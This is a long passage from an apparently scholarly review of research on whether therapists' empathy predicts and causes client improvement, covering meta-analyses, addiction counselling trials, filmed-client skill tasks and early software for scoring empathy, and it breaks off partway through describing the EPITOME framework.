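In 1984 C. H. Patterson published a review of these reviews and accused most of the reviewers of bias. He argued that they favoured specific techniques and had reported the evidence selectively and inaccurately. In his view, the evidence overwhelmingly supported Rogers. Eckert considered this view extreme, because Patterson played down a considerable body of unfavourable research and somewhat exaggerated the favourable findings. But he credited Patterson with pointing out that investigators had failed to correct for unreliable measures and had compared studies whose outcome measures were not comparable.

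The charge of bias is particularly hard to sustain against one of the 1977 reviews, by Mitchell, Bozarth and Krauft. All three had worked with Truax on the Arkansas project, and Bozarth later co-wrote a sympathetic history of research on client-centred therapy, so they had little reason to want the hypothesis to fail.

Both sides could have reached their conclusions honestly, because they were mostly counting significant results, a method that cannot settle such a dispute. If the true correlation is .28, a study with 61 clients has only about a 60 per cent chance of finding a significant relation, so about four in ten such studies would miss it. One reviewer could describe this record as strong support and another as a repeated failure to replicate. Even more studies would miss the relation if the therapists in some of them were unusually alike in empathy.

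### Pooling the correlations

A meta-analysis combines the size of the results from many studies. Elliott, Bohart, Watson and Greenberg published one on empathy and outcome in 2002 and updated it in 2011. They searched earlier reviews, databases and journals for studies that measured empathy specifically and related it to a measure of outcome. Each study also needed at least five clients with real clinical problems, an average of three or more sessions, and enough information to estimate a correlation.

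The search found 57 studies with 59 separate samples and 3,599 clients. The samples ranged from 6 to 320 clients and averaged 61. Therapy lasted 24 sessions on average. About half of the studies dated from before 1980, and Truax was an author of six, so the pooled result is not independent of the research it might be used to check. Both the Johns Hopkins study and the Arkansas project are included.

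Many older papers did not report correlations, so Elliott and colleagues had to estimate them. If a paper gave only a significance level, they converted it to a correlation (r). If it reported only that a result was not significant, they entered zero. If it mentioned a "nonsignificant trend", they entered half the value that would have been significant. In a study of 40 clients, for example, significance requires an r of about .31, so a trend would count as about .16. Entering zero probably makes the average too low if most of the unreported correlations were positive, but some could have been weakly negative.

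The 59 samples yielded 224 correlations, because many researchers used several measures of empathy or outcome. Kurtz and Grummon's study alone supplied 42. Elliott and colleagues first averaged the correlations within each sample so that such studies would not dominate the result. They then converted each average to Fisher's z, which is ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) and has a more regular sampling error than r. Finally, they averaged the z values, weighting each by the number of clients minus three, and converted the result back to r.

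The weighting can make a large difference. If r is .50 in a study of 23 clients and .10 in a study of 103, the simple average is .30. The z values are .549 and .100, with weights of 20 and 100. Their weighted average is .175, which converts back to an r of .17.

The pooled correlation by this method was .31 (95 per cent confidence interval .28 to .34). A slightly different method gave .30 for the same studies. When Elliott and colleagues treated all 224 correlations as separate results, the average fell to .24, partly because Kurtz and Grummon's 42 correlations were small.

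Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018), in *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, raised the total to 82 samples and 6,138 clients. The correlation was .28, with a confidence interval from .23 to .33. The drop from .31 in 2011 is well within the uncertainty of the two estimates. The wider interval is more surprising, because the analysis included 2,500 more clients. The 2011 interval was calculated on the assumption that every study was estimating the same true correlation. The same method would have given a 2018 interval of only about .26 to .30. The published interval is twice as wide, as would be expected if the calculation allowed the true correlation to differ between studies.

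Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because the weights are based on the number of clients and aren't adjusted for how few therapists some studies had.

No later meta-analysis appears to have updated the figure of .28. The most closely related one, *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, 2023), pooled studies of a single technique, reflecting back what the client has said, and found that it had virtually no relation to effectiveness.

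### How much the correlation varies

The pooled figure averages very different results. In a study of a behavioural programme for problem drinkers, Miller, Taylor and West (1980) found a correlation of .82 between outcome and supervisors' ratings of therapists' empathy. The Arkansas project found no significant correlation.

Elliott and colleagues used Cochran's Q to test whether sampling error could explain such differences. Q adds up the squared distances of the results from their average, each weighted by its precision. If all 59 samples had the same true correlation, Q should be about 58, but it was 212.3. A related statistic, I², gives the share of the variation that exceeds sampling error, which here is (212.3 − 58) / 212.3, or 73 per cent.

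The same figures allow a rough estimate of how far apart the true correlations are, which I² does not measure. On the z scale, the true values have a standard deviation of about .2. If they are normally distributed around the average, 95 per cent of the true correlations lie between about −.10 and .63. More empathy would then go with better outcomes in most settings, but in about one in fourteen the correlation would be zero or negative. The average of .31 is therefore a poor guide to the correlation in a new setting, especially one unlike those studied.

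Elliott and colleagues looked for characteristics that might explain the differences, including the therapist's school. The average correlation did not differ significantly between schools, although Rogers's followers put the most emphasis on empathy. It was .26 in humanistic therapies, which include Rogers's own, .31 in cognitive-behavioural therapy and .19 in psychodynamic therapy, which had only four samples. The larger set of studies did not confirm the suggestion from the 2002 analysis that empathy might matter most in cognitive-behavioural therapy. It also did not support the 1970s reviewers' view that the core conditions had a special role in client-centred therapy.

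The clearest pattern was that empathy predicted outcome less well among experienced therapists. The correlation between a therapist's experience and the size of the effect was −.29 when larger samples counted for more, but only −.19, and not significant, when they did not. Elliott and colleagues suggested that experienced therapists may all be fairly empathic, leaving little variation in empathy to correlate with outcome, or that they may have other skills that lead clients to forgive a misunderstanding. An experienced therapist who lacked empathy would do as badly as a beginner who lacked it under the first explanation, but might do quite well under the second.

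The effects were also slightly larger in group therapy, in outpatient settings and with more distressed clients. These patterns are tentative because they were statistically significant only in weighted analyses that treated the clients within a study as independent.

Mad in America, a news site critical of mainstream psychiatry, reports that the 2018 analysis found the strongest relation in a group of severely ill, chronically ill or imprisoned clients. It also quotes Elliott and colleagues as suggesting that empathy may be "at least as much a client variable" as a therapist variable. If so, an empathy score partly reflects how easy the client is to understand, and two equally able therapists could get different scores because their caseloads differ.

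### Clients, observers and tests of accuracy

The 2011 analysis also compared the different ways of measuring empathy.

| Who or what measured empathy | Samples | Correlation with outcome | Variance explained | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | 38 | .32 | 10% | 69% |
| Observer | 27 | .25 | 6% | 72% |
| Therapist | 11 | .20 | 4% | 53% |
| Test of empathic accuracy | 5 | .08 | 0.6% | 32% |

Barrett-Lennard had predicted that received empathy would relate most closely to outcome, and clients' ratings did correlate with it most strongly. But the difference between clients' and observers' ratings was small and not statistically significant. Part of it may also be due to the higher reliability of clients' ratings. If observers' ratings have a reliability of .65, as at York, and clients' questionnaires .86, as in Barrett-Lennard's own data, correcting for measurement error raises the correlations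 to .31 for observers and .35 for clients, and narrows the gap from .07 to .04.

The .25 figure for observers' ratings is more relevant to scoring recordings or transcripts than the overall average is. It comes mostly from versions of Truax's and Carkhuff's scales, on which a caring manner can account for much of the score.

Empathic accuracy was the only measure with no significant relation to outcome. This fits poorly with the theory that clients improve because their therapists understand them correctly, and Elliott and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence that predicting clients' views of themselves was effective. But the result is uncertain because it rests on only five samples. If the samples were of average size, the confidence interval would run from about −.03 to .19, so a modest relation is possible.

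The tests may also have measured the wrong kind of accuracy. In most of them, therapists had to predict how a client would fill in a questionnaire about symptoms or personality. A therapist could do this badly and still notice, at a particular moment, that the client had become ashamed. Ickes's method, which compares guesses about people's thoughts and feelings with their own reports, would better test the ability to notice such moments, but in 2011 nobody had yet used it in a study of outcome. The 2018 analysis again found that accuracy measures predicted outcome less well than the other three kinds of measure.

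### Unpublished studies and satisfied clients

If researchers publish significant results and leave the others unpublished, a meta-analysis of published studies will overestimate the correlation. Elliott and colleagues required studies to be published for inclusion in their 2011 meta-analysis, although their list contains the Arkansas team's grant report, a conference paper and one study labelled unpublished. The list omits two of the early studies that found no relation with outcome, by Katz and by Gonyea. These two studies may not have met the other criteria. Katz, for example, studied school students, who might not have had clinical problems.

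Publication bias usually makes published small studies report larger effects than large ones, because a small study needs a larger correlation to reach significance. Elliott and colleagues' data show no such pattern. The number of clients in a study was almost uncorrelated with the size of the effect (.06), and the correlation was slightly positive in the weighted analysis (.15). This is reassuring, but their method could have hidden the pattern. When a paper gave no figures for a nonsignificant result, they entered it as zero. Small studies are more likely to produce nonsignificant results, so this could have lowered the average effect for small studies more than for large ones.

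Eliminating the association would take a great many missing studies. Even halving the 2018 correlation, from .28 to .14, would take about 85 unpublished samples of average size in which the correlation averaged zero, which is more samples than the analysis included. A smaller number could still reduce the correlation noticeably, and psychology students in the 1960s and 1970s wrote many theses on the core conditions that never became journal articles.

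When satisfaction is the outcome measure, a client who says "My therapist understood me" and "I was satisfied with my therapy" may be expressing the same opinion twice. Elliott and colleagues accepted satisfaction as an outcome, but only 6 per cent of their correlations involved it. Even if those correlations had averaged .60, about twice the overall figure, removing them would have lowered the average only from .31 to about .29.

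Satisfaction is the most obvious case, but the analysis also accepted clients' and therapists' estimates of how much the client had changed, and ratings of progress after a single session. These too can reflect a general feeling about the therapy, as the overall ratings at Johns Hopkins may have done. Eckert tested for this with another core condition, warmth. He asked 77 former outpatients how warmly their therapists had regarded them, and compared their answers with several measures of outcome. The therapist's warmth was significantly related to the clients' overall ratings of their improvement, but not to the change in their symptom scores from before therapy to after it, even after correcting for how severe the symptoms had been at the start.

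Eckert also cited several studies in which clients' ratings of their own improvement depended more on how well they felt at the end of therapy than on how much they had changed, even when the question asked specifically about change. A client who was only mildly troubled at the start might therefore leave therapy feeling well, credit it with a large improvement, and remember the therapist fondly.

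Vitinius, Tieden and colleagues (2018), in *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success*, used a stronger outcome measure but had a similar problem with timing. They studied 86 former inpatients of a psychotherapy ward in Cologne and measured change with a depression questionnaire that patients had first completed on admission. Patients who rated their therapists as more empathic had improved more (r = .24). But they rated the therapists 10 to 38 months after leaving hospital, when they also reported their current symptoms. Someone who had become depressed again might have remembered the therapist as colder. The ward also had only four therapists, the same number as at Johns Hopkins.

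Some evidence suggests that shared opinions do not fully explain the association. The reviewers of the 1970s noted that clients' ratings of the therapist predicted outcome at least as well as judges' ratings did, even when someone other than the client assessed the outcome. In the 2011 meta-analysis, correlations were slightly but not significantly higher for more general outcome measures, such as satisfaction, and the weighted analysis found no difference. Ratings by observers, who have no stake in whether the client feels satisfied, also predicted outcome.

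### What a correlation of .28 means

The square of .28 is .078, so empathy explains about 8 per cent of the variance in outcome. In their 2011 chapter, Elliott and colleagues argued that empathy typically explains more of it than the choice of treatment method, which accounts for 1 to 8 per cent by one estimate. But these figures are not comparable, because researchers can estimate the effect of a treatment by assigning clients to it at random, whereas the figure for empathy also includes anything else that makes empathy and improvement occur together.

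A correlation of .28, converted in the same way as the earlier example of .30, means that 64 per cent of clients improve in the high-empathy half and 36 per cent in the low-empathy half. This popular conversion exaggerates the difference here because most of the pooled correlations come from continuous scores, not from two categories. If both sets of scores follow a normal curve, the proportion of the high-empathy half who do better than the average client is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. For an r of .28, that is 59 per cent, compared with 41 per cent in the low-empathy half. The gap is 18 percentage points instead of 28 because each half includes many therapists who are close to the middle and hardly differ.

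The difference was much larger in the 1966 Johns Hopkins figures, with 90 per cent of patients improving in one group and 50 per cent in the other. These rates correspond to a correlation of .44 between group and improvement. With the same overall improvement rate of 70 per cent, a correlation of .28 would give 83 per cent against 57 per cent, a gap of 26 points instead of 40.

The two results are still compatible. Even if the 40 patients were independent cases, the confidence interval around .44 would run from about .15 to .66, and with only four therapists the real uncertainty is greater. Well-known early studies often have unusually large effects, partly because large effects attract attention. Later research supports Truax and Carkhuff's claim that empathy and improvement go together, but the association is smaller and less dependable than their best-known figures suggest.

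### The therapeutic alliance and other qualities

After 1978, many researchers turned from the core conditions to the therapeutic alliance, the working partnership between client and therapist. In the psychologist Edward Bordin's influential version, it consists of agreement on the goals of therapy, agreement on the tasks for achieving them, and a personal bond. A typical questionnaire item is "We agree on what is important for me to work on." A client could endorse this item even if the therapist was rather distant, or reject it if an empathic therapist had not agreed on a plan with them.

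Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, pooled 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients. The alliance correlated with outcome at .278 in face-to-face therapy and .275 in internet-based therapy. The face-to-face correlation is almost identical to the one for empathy, but it is based on about five times as many patients. Meta-analysts have found similar correlations for other qualities of the therapist.

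| Quality | Samples | Clients | Correlation with outcome | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy (2018) | 82 | 6,138 | .28 | .23 to .33 |
| Therapeutic alliance | 295 | Over 30,000 | .28 | .26 to .30 |
| Genuineness | 16 | 863 | .24 | .12 to .36 |
| Therapist's credibility | 10 | 1,161 | .35 | .19 to .50 |

The genuineness figure comes from *Congruence/Genuineness* by Kolden, Klein and colleagues (2011). The last row is from *Therapist and treatment credibility in treatment outcomes*, which pooled studies of how credible clients found their therapists. Its correlation is larger, but it is based on only ten samples, so the difference may not be real.

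These percentages of variance cannot be added together, because the qualities overlap. *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy*, a meta-analysis, found an average correlation of .50 between empathy and alliance. If each also correlates .28 with outcome, the two together explain about 10.5 per cent of the variance, whereas adding their separate shares would give almost 16 per cent. Either one adds only about 2.6 percentage points to a prediction that already includes the other.

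The overlap was greatest when the same person rated both qualities, and those ratings may barely have distinguished between them. The four correlations in the table may therefore mainly reflect one favourable impression of the therapist. But the qualities may really occur together, because clients trust therapists who understand them and find it easier to agree on a plan.

Alliance researchers have done more to separate the therapist's contribution from the client's. *Psychotherapy Works*, a review of the evidence for psychotherapy, reports that therapists who form better alliances on average also have somewhat better results. The pooled correlation for empathy mixes differences between therapists with differences among clients of the same therapist, so it cannot show how much a client would gain by moving to a more empathic therapist.

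## Whether empathy causes improvement

Empathy and improvement would be correlated if being understood helped clients recover, but they could also be correlated for four other reasons, even if empathy had no effect. Clients who are already getting better may think more highly of their therapist. Some clients may be both easier to understand and more likely to recover. Empathic therapists may have other skills, or a better relationship with the client, that cause the improvement. If clients rate both the therapist and the outcome, contented clients will tend to rate both highly.

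| Rival explanation | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Improving clients rate the therapist higher | Empathy still predicts outcome when researchers measure it before clients improve, or outside their therapy |
| Easier clients draw out more empathy | The correlation persists when researchers assign clients to therapists at random |
| Empathy stands in for a good relationship or a skilled therapist | Clients do better when researchers raise empathy and change nothing else |
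| The same person rates both | The correlation persists when one person rates empathy and another judges the outcome |

Having the same person rate both empathy and outcome doesn't fully explain the correlation, because observers' ratings of empathy also correlate with outcome, at .25. The hardest explanation to test is that some other quality that accompanies empathy causes the improvement. To test it, a researcher would have to tell some therapists to be less understanding with people in distress, and those therapists would find it hard to do so without also becoming colder or less encouraging. Researchers can vary a chatbot's empathy more easily, but most of the evidence about human therapists is indirect.

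### Estimating influence in both directions

Burns and Nolen-Hoeksema (1992), in *Therapeutic empathy and recovery from depression in cognitive-behavioral therapy*, tried to separate the effect of empathy on depression from the effect of depression on empathy ratings. They studied 185 outpatients, who rated their therapists' empathy. The patients had 12 weeks of cognitive therapy, according to NFKT's *Empati skala for terapeut* (2017), a Norwegian translation of the empathy questionnaire.

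A correlation alone cannot separate the two effects. Suppose that empathy ratings and recovery correlate at r, and that nothing else connects them. Let b be the effect of empathy on recovery and c the effect of recovery on empathy ratings, both in standard deviations. Then:

b = (r − c) / (1 − rc)

This is one equation with two unknowns, the effect of empathy on recovery (b) and the effect of recovery on the empathy ratings (c). If r is .30 and c is zero, b is .30. With the same r, b is about .16 if c is .15, and zero if c is .30. If c is .50, b is −.24, which would mean that empathy slows recovery.

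Burns and Nolen-Hoeksema used a structural equation model, which estimates the effect of empathy on depression together with the effect of depression on empathy ratings. To get a single answer, the researcher has to add variables that are assumed to affect either the ratings or depression directly, but not both. Suppose two therapists have similar patients, but one therapist's patients rate empathy 4 points higher and finish 2 points less depressed. If the therapists differ only in empathy, each point of empathy reduces depression by half a point, regardless of how depression affects the ratings. But if the more empathic therapist also sets better homework, that estimate wrongly includes the benefit of the homework.

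In the model, empathy had a moderate-to-large effect on recovery, while depression had quite a small effect on empathy ratings. Homework had a separate effect. Novice therapists' patients improved less than other patients even after adjustment for empathy and homework, so something else about the therapists apparently mattered too.

The evidence from patients with borderline personality disorder depends less heavily on the model. These patients improved less than the others but rated their therapists as just as empathic. If the ratings merely reflected improvement, theirs should have been lower. Patients who left therapy early provide weaker evidence. They did less homework, improved less and gave lower empathy ratings, but a patient who sees no benefit might well stop doing the homework, lose faith in the therapist and leave.

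Burns and Nolen-Hoeksema said they had demonstrated a causal effect. This claim is too strong, because nobody had varied empathy experimentally. A hopeful patient might both feel understood and recover quickly, and the effect of hope could then appear in the model as an effect of empathy.

### Drinkers assigned to counsellors at random

Addiction researchers have often assigned clients to counsellors at random, which makes it unlikely that the more empathic counsellors simply had easier clients. The best-known example is the 1980 study by Miller, Taylor and West. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009) describes how William R. Miller trained nine counsellors in both a behavioural programme for problem drinkers and accurate empathy. Three supervisors observed the counsellors and independently ranked them by empathic understanding. The rankings correlated .82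 with clients' drinking six months later, .71 after a year and .51 after two years.

Supervisors judged the counsellors' empathy, and the outcome was how much the clients drank, so a client's general contentment could not have inflated both. But the supervisors may have heard clients talk about their progress during the sessions, and judged counsellors more empathic when their clients were drinking less.

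Nine counsellors is also a very small sample. The 95 per cent confidence interval around the correlation runs from .34 to .96 at six months and from −.23 to .88 at two years. Miller and Rose put the probability of getting the six-month result by chance at less than one in 10,000. With nine pairs of scores it would be about seven in 1,000, so they apparently counted clients as independent cases. Seven in 1,000 is still impressive. Valle reported a similar result in 1981, when alcoholism counsellors' client-centred skills accounted for a substantial share of the variation in relapse among randomly assigned clients.

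Even when clients are randomly assigned, empathic counsellors may be better in other ways. Researchers can address this by comparing clients of the same counsellor, whose general ability stays roughly constant. Moyers and colleagues did this in 2016 with data from COMBINE, a large American trial of treatments for alcohol dependence. *Does the Relationship Matter?* (O'Sickey, 2018) reports that clients drank less after treatment if their therapist had shown them more empathy than that therapist's average.

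But within one therapist's caseload, differences between clients could again explain the link between empathy and outcome. A therapist may find a friendly, motivated drinker easier to understand, and such a client may also be more likely to cut down. O'Sickey tested one version of this idea with 700 COMBINE clients and found that their hostility was unrelated to their therapists' empathy. Motivation or the severity of the drinking problem could still explain the link.

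### The claim that low empathy does harm

Miller's group also compared counsellors with a self-help book. William R. Miller's *Featured Research* summarises six studies in which clients who took a guidebook home did about as well, on average, as clients who saw a therapist. In the 1980 study, 60 per cent of the clients with the book had a successful outcome, while success rates for the nine counsellors ranged from 25 to 100 per cent. Five counsellors did better than the book, one did equally well and three did worse. Miller suggests that the clients of those three might have been better off with the book.

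This resembles Truax and Carkhuff's argument for harm, but with a specific benchmark. Even so, small caseloads could produce low success rates by chance. If all nine counsellors had a true success rate of 60 per cent and saw four clients each, there would be about an 83 per cent chance that at least one would succeed with 25 per cent of clients or fewer. With eight clients each, the chance would be about 37 per cent. Chance would less easily explain why the less successful counsellors were also the less empathic ones. But a counsellor could do worse than a useful book without leaving clients worse off than they would have been with no help.

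Moyers and Miller (2013), in *Is low therapist empathy toxic?*, reviewed the wider evidence from addiction treatment. They linked low-empathy and confrontational counselling to more dropout and relapse, a weaker alliance and less change. They recommended that addiction services consider empathic listening when hiring and training counsellors, partly to prevent harm. Hiring for empathy makes sense even if empathy is only a marker of a good counsellor, because a service that hires empathic people also gets their other qualities. But if those other qualities cause the improvement, training counsellors to listen empathically may achieve little.

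In *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993) tested the effect of counselling style by randomly assigning 42 problem drinkers to two sessions of either confrontational or client-centred counselling, or to a waiting list. According to Miller and Rose, the same counsellors delivered both styles, so the comparison did not depend on who the counsellors were. Recordings confirmed that the styles differed. Clients in the client-centred group talked about changing roughly twice as much as those in the confrontational group and resisted half as much.

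The two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking. Clients in the counselled groups drank 57 per cent less within six weeks and maintained the reduction for a year. Yet the more a therapist confronted a client, the more the client was drinking a year later (r = .65). Miller's summary of the research mentions this correlation but not the lack of a difference between the randomly assigned groups.

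If confrontation caused the drinking, the group that received more of it should have drunk more. The correlation could instead have arisen because therapists confronted the clients who resisted most, and those clients would have drunk more anyway. The experiment was too small to distinguish between these explanations. With about 14 people in each group, a difference had to be very large, about 1.1 standard deviations, for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

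There is better evidence that counselling style affects what happens during a session. Miller and Rose cite a 1985 study by Patterson and Forgatch in which clinicians switched between directive and reflective styles within sessions. Clients' resistance rose and fell as the style changed. A client's personality could not explain this pattern, since the same client resisted more under one style than the other.

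### Therapists' responses to filmed clients

The facilitative interpersonal skills task shows every therapist the same clients on film. For *Therapist Effects*, Anderson, Ogles and colleagues (2009) hired actors to perform scenes from recordings of difficult therapy sessions. The four clients are an angry one who says the therapist can't help, a silent and withdrawn one, a confused one who defers to the therapist on everything, and a controlling one who blames others. Each appears in two scenes of about two minutes. The therapist has to reply aloud at set points, as if the client were in the room.

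Two clinicians rate each recorded reply from 1 to 5 on ten items, including empathy, warmth, verbal fluency, emotional expression, persuasiveness, hopefulness and the ability to form a bond. The score is therefore a broad measure of how well a therapist handles a difficult conversation. A therapist with only average empathy could score well by being fluent and persuasive.

The 2009 study used the task with 25 therapists at a university counselling centre, who had treated 1,141 clients. The clients filled in a 45-item questionnaire on their symptoms and functioning at each session, and improved by about one point per session on average. One therapist's clients improved much more slowly than everyone else's, so the researchers left that therapist out of the main analysis. Among the remaining 24, therapists' task scores correlated .47 with their clients' average rate of improvement (confidence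 interval .08 to .73).

The therapist's age also predicted improvement at first, but when the analysis included age, a questionnaire on social skills and the task score together, only the task score was significant. Each extra point on the task was associated with about 0.03 points more improvement per session. Task scores ranged from about 20 to 37, so over nine sessions, the average length of therapy, the difference in improvement between the lowest and highest scorers would be four to five points. The developers of the questionnaire used to measure improvement treat a change of 14 points as reliable for an individual client.

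A client's mood could not have influenced the clinicians who scored the task, and easy clients could not have improved a therapist's replies to the film. But Anderson and colleagues did not assign clients to therapists at random, and 77 per cent of the questionnaire data came from before the therapists did the task. Years of successful cases might have made a therapist sound more hopeful and persuasive, so success could have produced the skill as well as resulted from it.

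A later trial, reported in *Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and training status* (Anderson, Crowley and colleagues, 2015), dealt with some of these problems. Fifty-six doctoral students applied to act as therapists, and the researchers chose people who scored in the top or bottom quarter on the social skills questionnaire. Those in the high-skill group also had to score above average on the filmed task. Of the 23 therapists, 11 were training in clinical psychology and 12 were studying other subjects, such as biology or history, and had no training as therapists.

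The researchers screened 2,713 undergraduates for severe distress and randomly assigned those with a diagnosable disorder to a group of therapists or to a waiting list. Each therapist was to see two clients for seven sessions, and 45 clients completed the study with a therapist. The researchers randomised which clients saw high-skill therapists, but they could not randomise the therapists' skill. The high-skill therapists may also have been more confident, more intelligent or better liked, and the trial could not separate these advantages from empathy.

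The table gives the average improvement on each measure. For the two overall ratings, it gives the rating itself, on a scale from −5 to +5.

| Measure | Judged by | High-skill therapists | Low-skill therapists | Waiting list | High and low differ significantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms and functioning, 45 items | Client | 27.0 | 13.6 | 9.5 | Yes |
| Symptom checklist, 90 items | Client | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.25 | No |
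| Problems with other people | Client | 25.0 | 4.7 | 12.4 | Yes |
| Severity of three main complaints | Clinical interview | 1.28 | 0.87 | 0.63 | No |
| General functioning | Clinician | 12.0 | 7.5 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Overall change | Client | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.1 | No |
| Overall change | Clinician | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 | Yes |

The clinicians' ratings are especially valuable because they apparently did not know which therapists were highly skilled. Both ratings favoured the high-skill group. On the 45-item questionnaire, part of that group's advantage came from different starting points. Clients of high-skill therapists began 6.3 points worse than clients of low-skill therapists and ended 7.1 points better. Poor initial scores tend to improve somewhat on retesting whatever the therapist does, so the 13.4-point difference in improvement probably exaggerates the effect. The initial differences were not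 statistically significant, but chance differences can still matter in a trial of this size.

The averages also leave out people who quit early. One client of a high-skill therapist dropped out, compared with six clients of low-skill therapists. Three of the six withdrew after a phone call with the therapist to arrange the first appointment. The numbers are too small to rule out chance, but they fit Moyers and Miller's claim about dropout.

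The trial gives less support to the claim that unskilled therapists do harm. Their clients improved significantly more than people on the waiting list on two of the seven measures and did not do significantly worse on any. They improved less than people on the waiting list on problems with other people, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Clinical training made no significant difference to outcome, which recalls Truax and Lister's success with untrained aides.

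When Anderson and colleagues analysed the therapists' scores separately, the social skills questionnaire predicted improvement on the 45-item measure and the filmed task did not. The 2009 study had found the reverse. A self-report scale of empathy, taken from a personality test, narrowly predicted improvement in the trial. But it correlated .68 with the filmed task, so with 23 therapists nobody could tell which quality mattered. Many of the clients may also have differed from ordinary clients, because they had not sought therapy and the researchers paid them to take part.

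### Why counting reflections predicts so little

Therapists who often tell clients what they have understood do not seem to get better results, although one might expect them to if empathy helps. Elliott and four colleagues tested this in 2023 by pooling 43 samples, with 2,710 clients, in which researchers had counted empathic reflections or noted whether they were present. The pooled correlation was about .02 with effectiveness and .03 with outcome at the end of therapy (confidence interval −.06 to .13). Reflections also did not predict what clients did next in the session. Complex reflections, which add a guess about what the client has left unsaid, did no better than simple ones.

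Elliott and colleagues still hold that empathy itself is related to outcome, with the pooled correlation of .28. They distinguish the technique of reflection from the quality of empathy, because a count treats every reflection as equal. They give two examples from the therapy of a client they call Paula. In one, the therapist sums up how Paula is learning to stand up for herself without being too aggressive, and she starts to agree before the therapist has finished. In the other, the therapist guesses wrongly why she feels like a failure. Paula is silent, sighs deeply, and waits almost nine seconds before saying no. Both would count as reflections, although only the first showed understanding. If good reflections help and bad ones set the client back, their effects could cancel out.

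A near-zero result is also less surprising once the expected correlation between reflections and outcome is calculated. In Rennie and colleagues' York study, the category of remarks that included reflections correlated .39 with rated empathy. If observers' ratings of empathy correlate .25 with outcome, and reflections matter only through that empathy, the expected correlation is .39 × .25, or about .10, which is within the confidence interval for outcome at the end of therapy. Entering zero for unreported nonsignificant results, as in the 2011 meta-analysis, may also have lowered the average.

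Good therapists may also adjust how often they use reflections. Suppose a therapist reflects more with clients who are stuck, because those clients need more help to explain themselves. These clients will probably have worse outcomes than the rest even if the reflections help them. The correlation between reflections and outcome could then be zero or negative, much as people who take more medicine are often sicker.

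A critic could instead argue that empathy ratings correlate with outcome because they reflect the rater's general opinion of the therapist. Counting reflections leaves little room for that opinion, which may be why the correlation disappears when researchers count specific behaviour. Elliott and colleagues could not decide between these views in their 2023 analysis, because they found no quantitative studies of how skilfully therapists delivered their reflections. The analysis does show that we cannot expect better results merely because a therapist or program produces more reflections.

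### Miller and Moyers's case for a causal effect

Miller and Moyers (2021), in *Effective Psychotherapists*, think the evidence is already strong enough to conclude that empathy improves outcomes. They credit Truax and Carkhuff with showing that researchers could define, measure and teach qualities such as empathy, and that these qualities predict outcome. They also say extensive evidence shows that such skills "facilitate better client outcomes" in many kinds of treatment. They object to calling them "common factors", because many therapists lack them. In Hans Strupp's 1960 study, fewer than 5 per cent of 2,474 responses from 126 psychiatrists showed even mild warmth.

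There is good evidence from several studies that some therapists get better results because of how they deal with people. In the addiction counselling research, clients were assigned at random, so the counsellors with better results are unlikely to have had easier clients. The filmed task rules out the client's influence on the score, and the later trial found benefits that clinicians could see as well as clients. Each rival explanation fits some of the studies, but only several of them together could explain all the results without any effect of the therapist's interpersonal skill.

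Empathy may not be the skill responsible for better outcomes. The supervisors in 1980 may have ranked counsellors partly on general competence, and scores on the filmed task depend as much on persuasiveness and fluency as on understanding. Trials of motivational interviewing have the same problem. Miller and Rose describe three in which adding a single session to a treatment programme doubled the rate of total abstinence three to six months later. This is experimental evidence for the whole method, which also includes deliberately drawing out the client's own reasons for change. In Project MATCH, a trial with 1,726 clients, a four-session version that added feedback on the client's drinking did about as well as two 12-session treatments. This is a good argument for its efficiency, but it does not show how much empathy contributed.

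Miller and Moyers also say that therapists can improve these skills, and Elliott and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which training raised empathy, but they add that its effect on clients' outcomes is unknown. A convincing trial would randomly assign therapists to empathy training or to equally engaging training in something else, and then randomly assign clients to the therapists. If clients of the empathy-trained therapists improved more, and the two groups of therapists differed mainly in empathy, the claim that empathy causes improvement would be much harder to dispute.

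## Scoring empathy with software

Scoring recorded therapy by hand takes a long time, so computer scientists have built software to do it. The first systems predicted the ratings that trained observers had given to recorded sessions. Later ones scored written replies on several scales, and the newest use a model judge, a general-purpose language model prompted with a scale to produce a numerical score.

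### Predicting ratings from words and voice

*Rate My Therapist* (2015) used software to score empathy in audio recordings of 200 motivational interviewing sessions that human raters had already scored. Speech recognition software transcribed the recordings, and a statistical model compared the counsellor's words with word sequences typical of high-empathy and low-empathy sessions. If "it sounds like" occurs mostly in high-empathy sessions, each use of it raises the predicted score. The predicted ratings for the sessions correlated .65 with the human ratings. The software had learned which phrases go with high ratings and could not check what a client meant, though some of those phrases may be fair signs of understanding.

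Other researchers have looked for empathy in the voice. *CUEMPATHY* (Tao, Chui and colleagues, 2022) describes 156 recorded sessions between trainee counsellors and clients in Hong Kong, four from each of 39 pairs. Observers rated every session on the Therapist Empathy Scale. To measure loudness matching, the researchers subtracted each speaker's own average loudness, then averaged the absolute difference between each client turn and the therapist's reply over the session. A small average difference means that the therapist's volume followed the client's. This average correlated −.17 with rated empathy, so therapists who matched their clients more closely scored slightly higher. Loudness matching explained about 3 per cent of the variance in rated empathy, and even that is uncertain because the 156 sessions came from only 39 pairs.

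The clients in these sessions also filled in the Relationship Inventory. Their empathy ratings correlated −.07 with the observers' ratings, even though the average of two observers had a reliability of .90. Software that reproduced the observers' scores perfectly would have been almost useless for predicting how well understood these clients felt. Tao and colleagues correlated loudness matching with the observers' empathy ratings, not with any measure of client improvement, although their abstract describes it as associated with "the psychotherapy outcomes".

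### EPITOME's three scores

In 2020 Ashish Sharma and colleagues published EPITOME, a framework for scoring empathy in online peer support, where someone writes about a problem and a stranger replies. It scores each reply 0 (none), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong) on three components:

- Emotional reactions: the reply expresses warmth, compassion or concern.
- Interpretations: the reply communicates an understanding of the person's feelings and experiences.
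- Explorations: the reply tries to find out more about those feelings and experiences.

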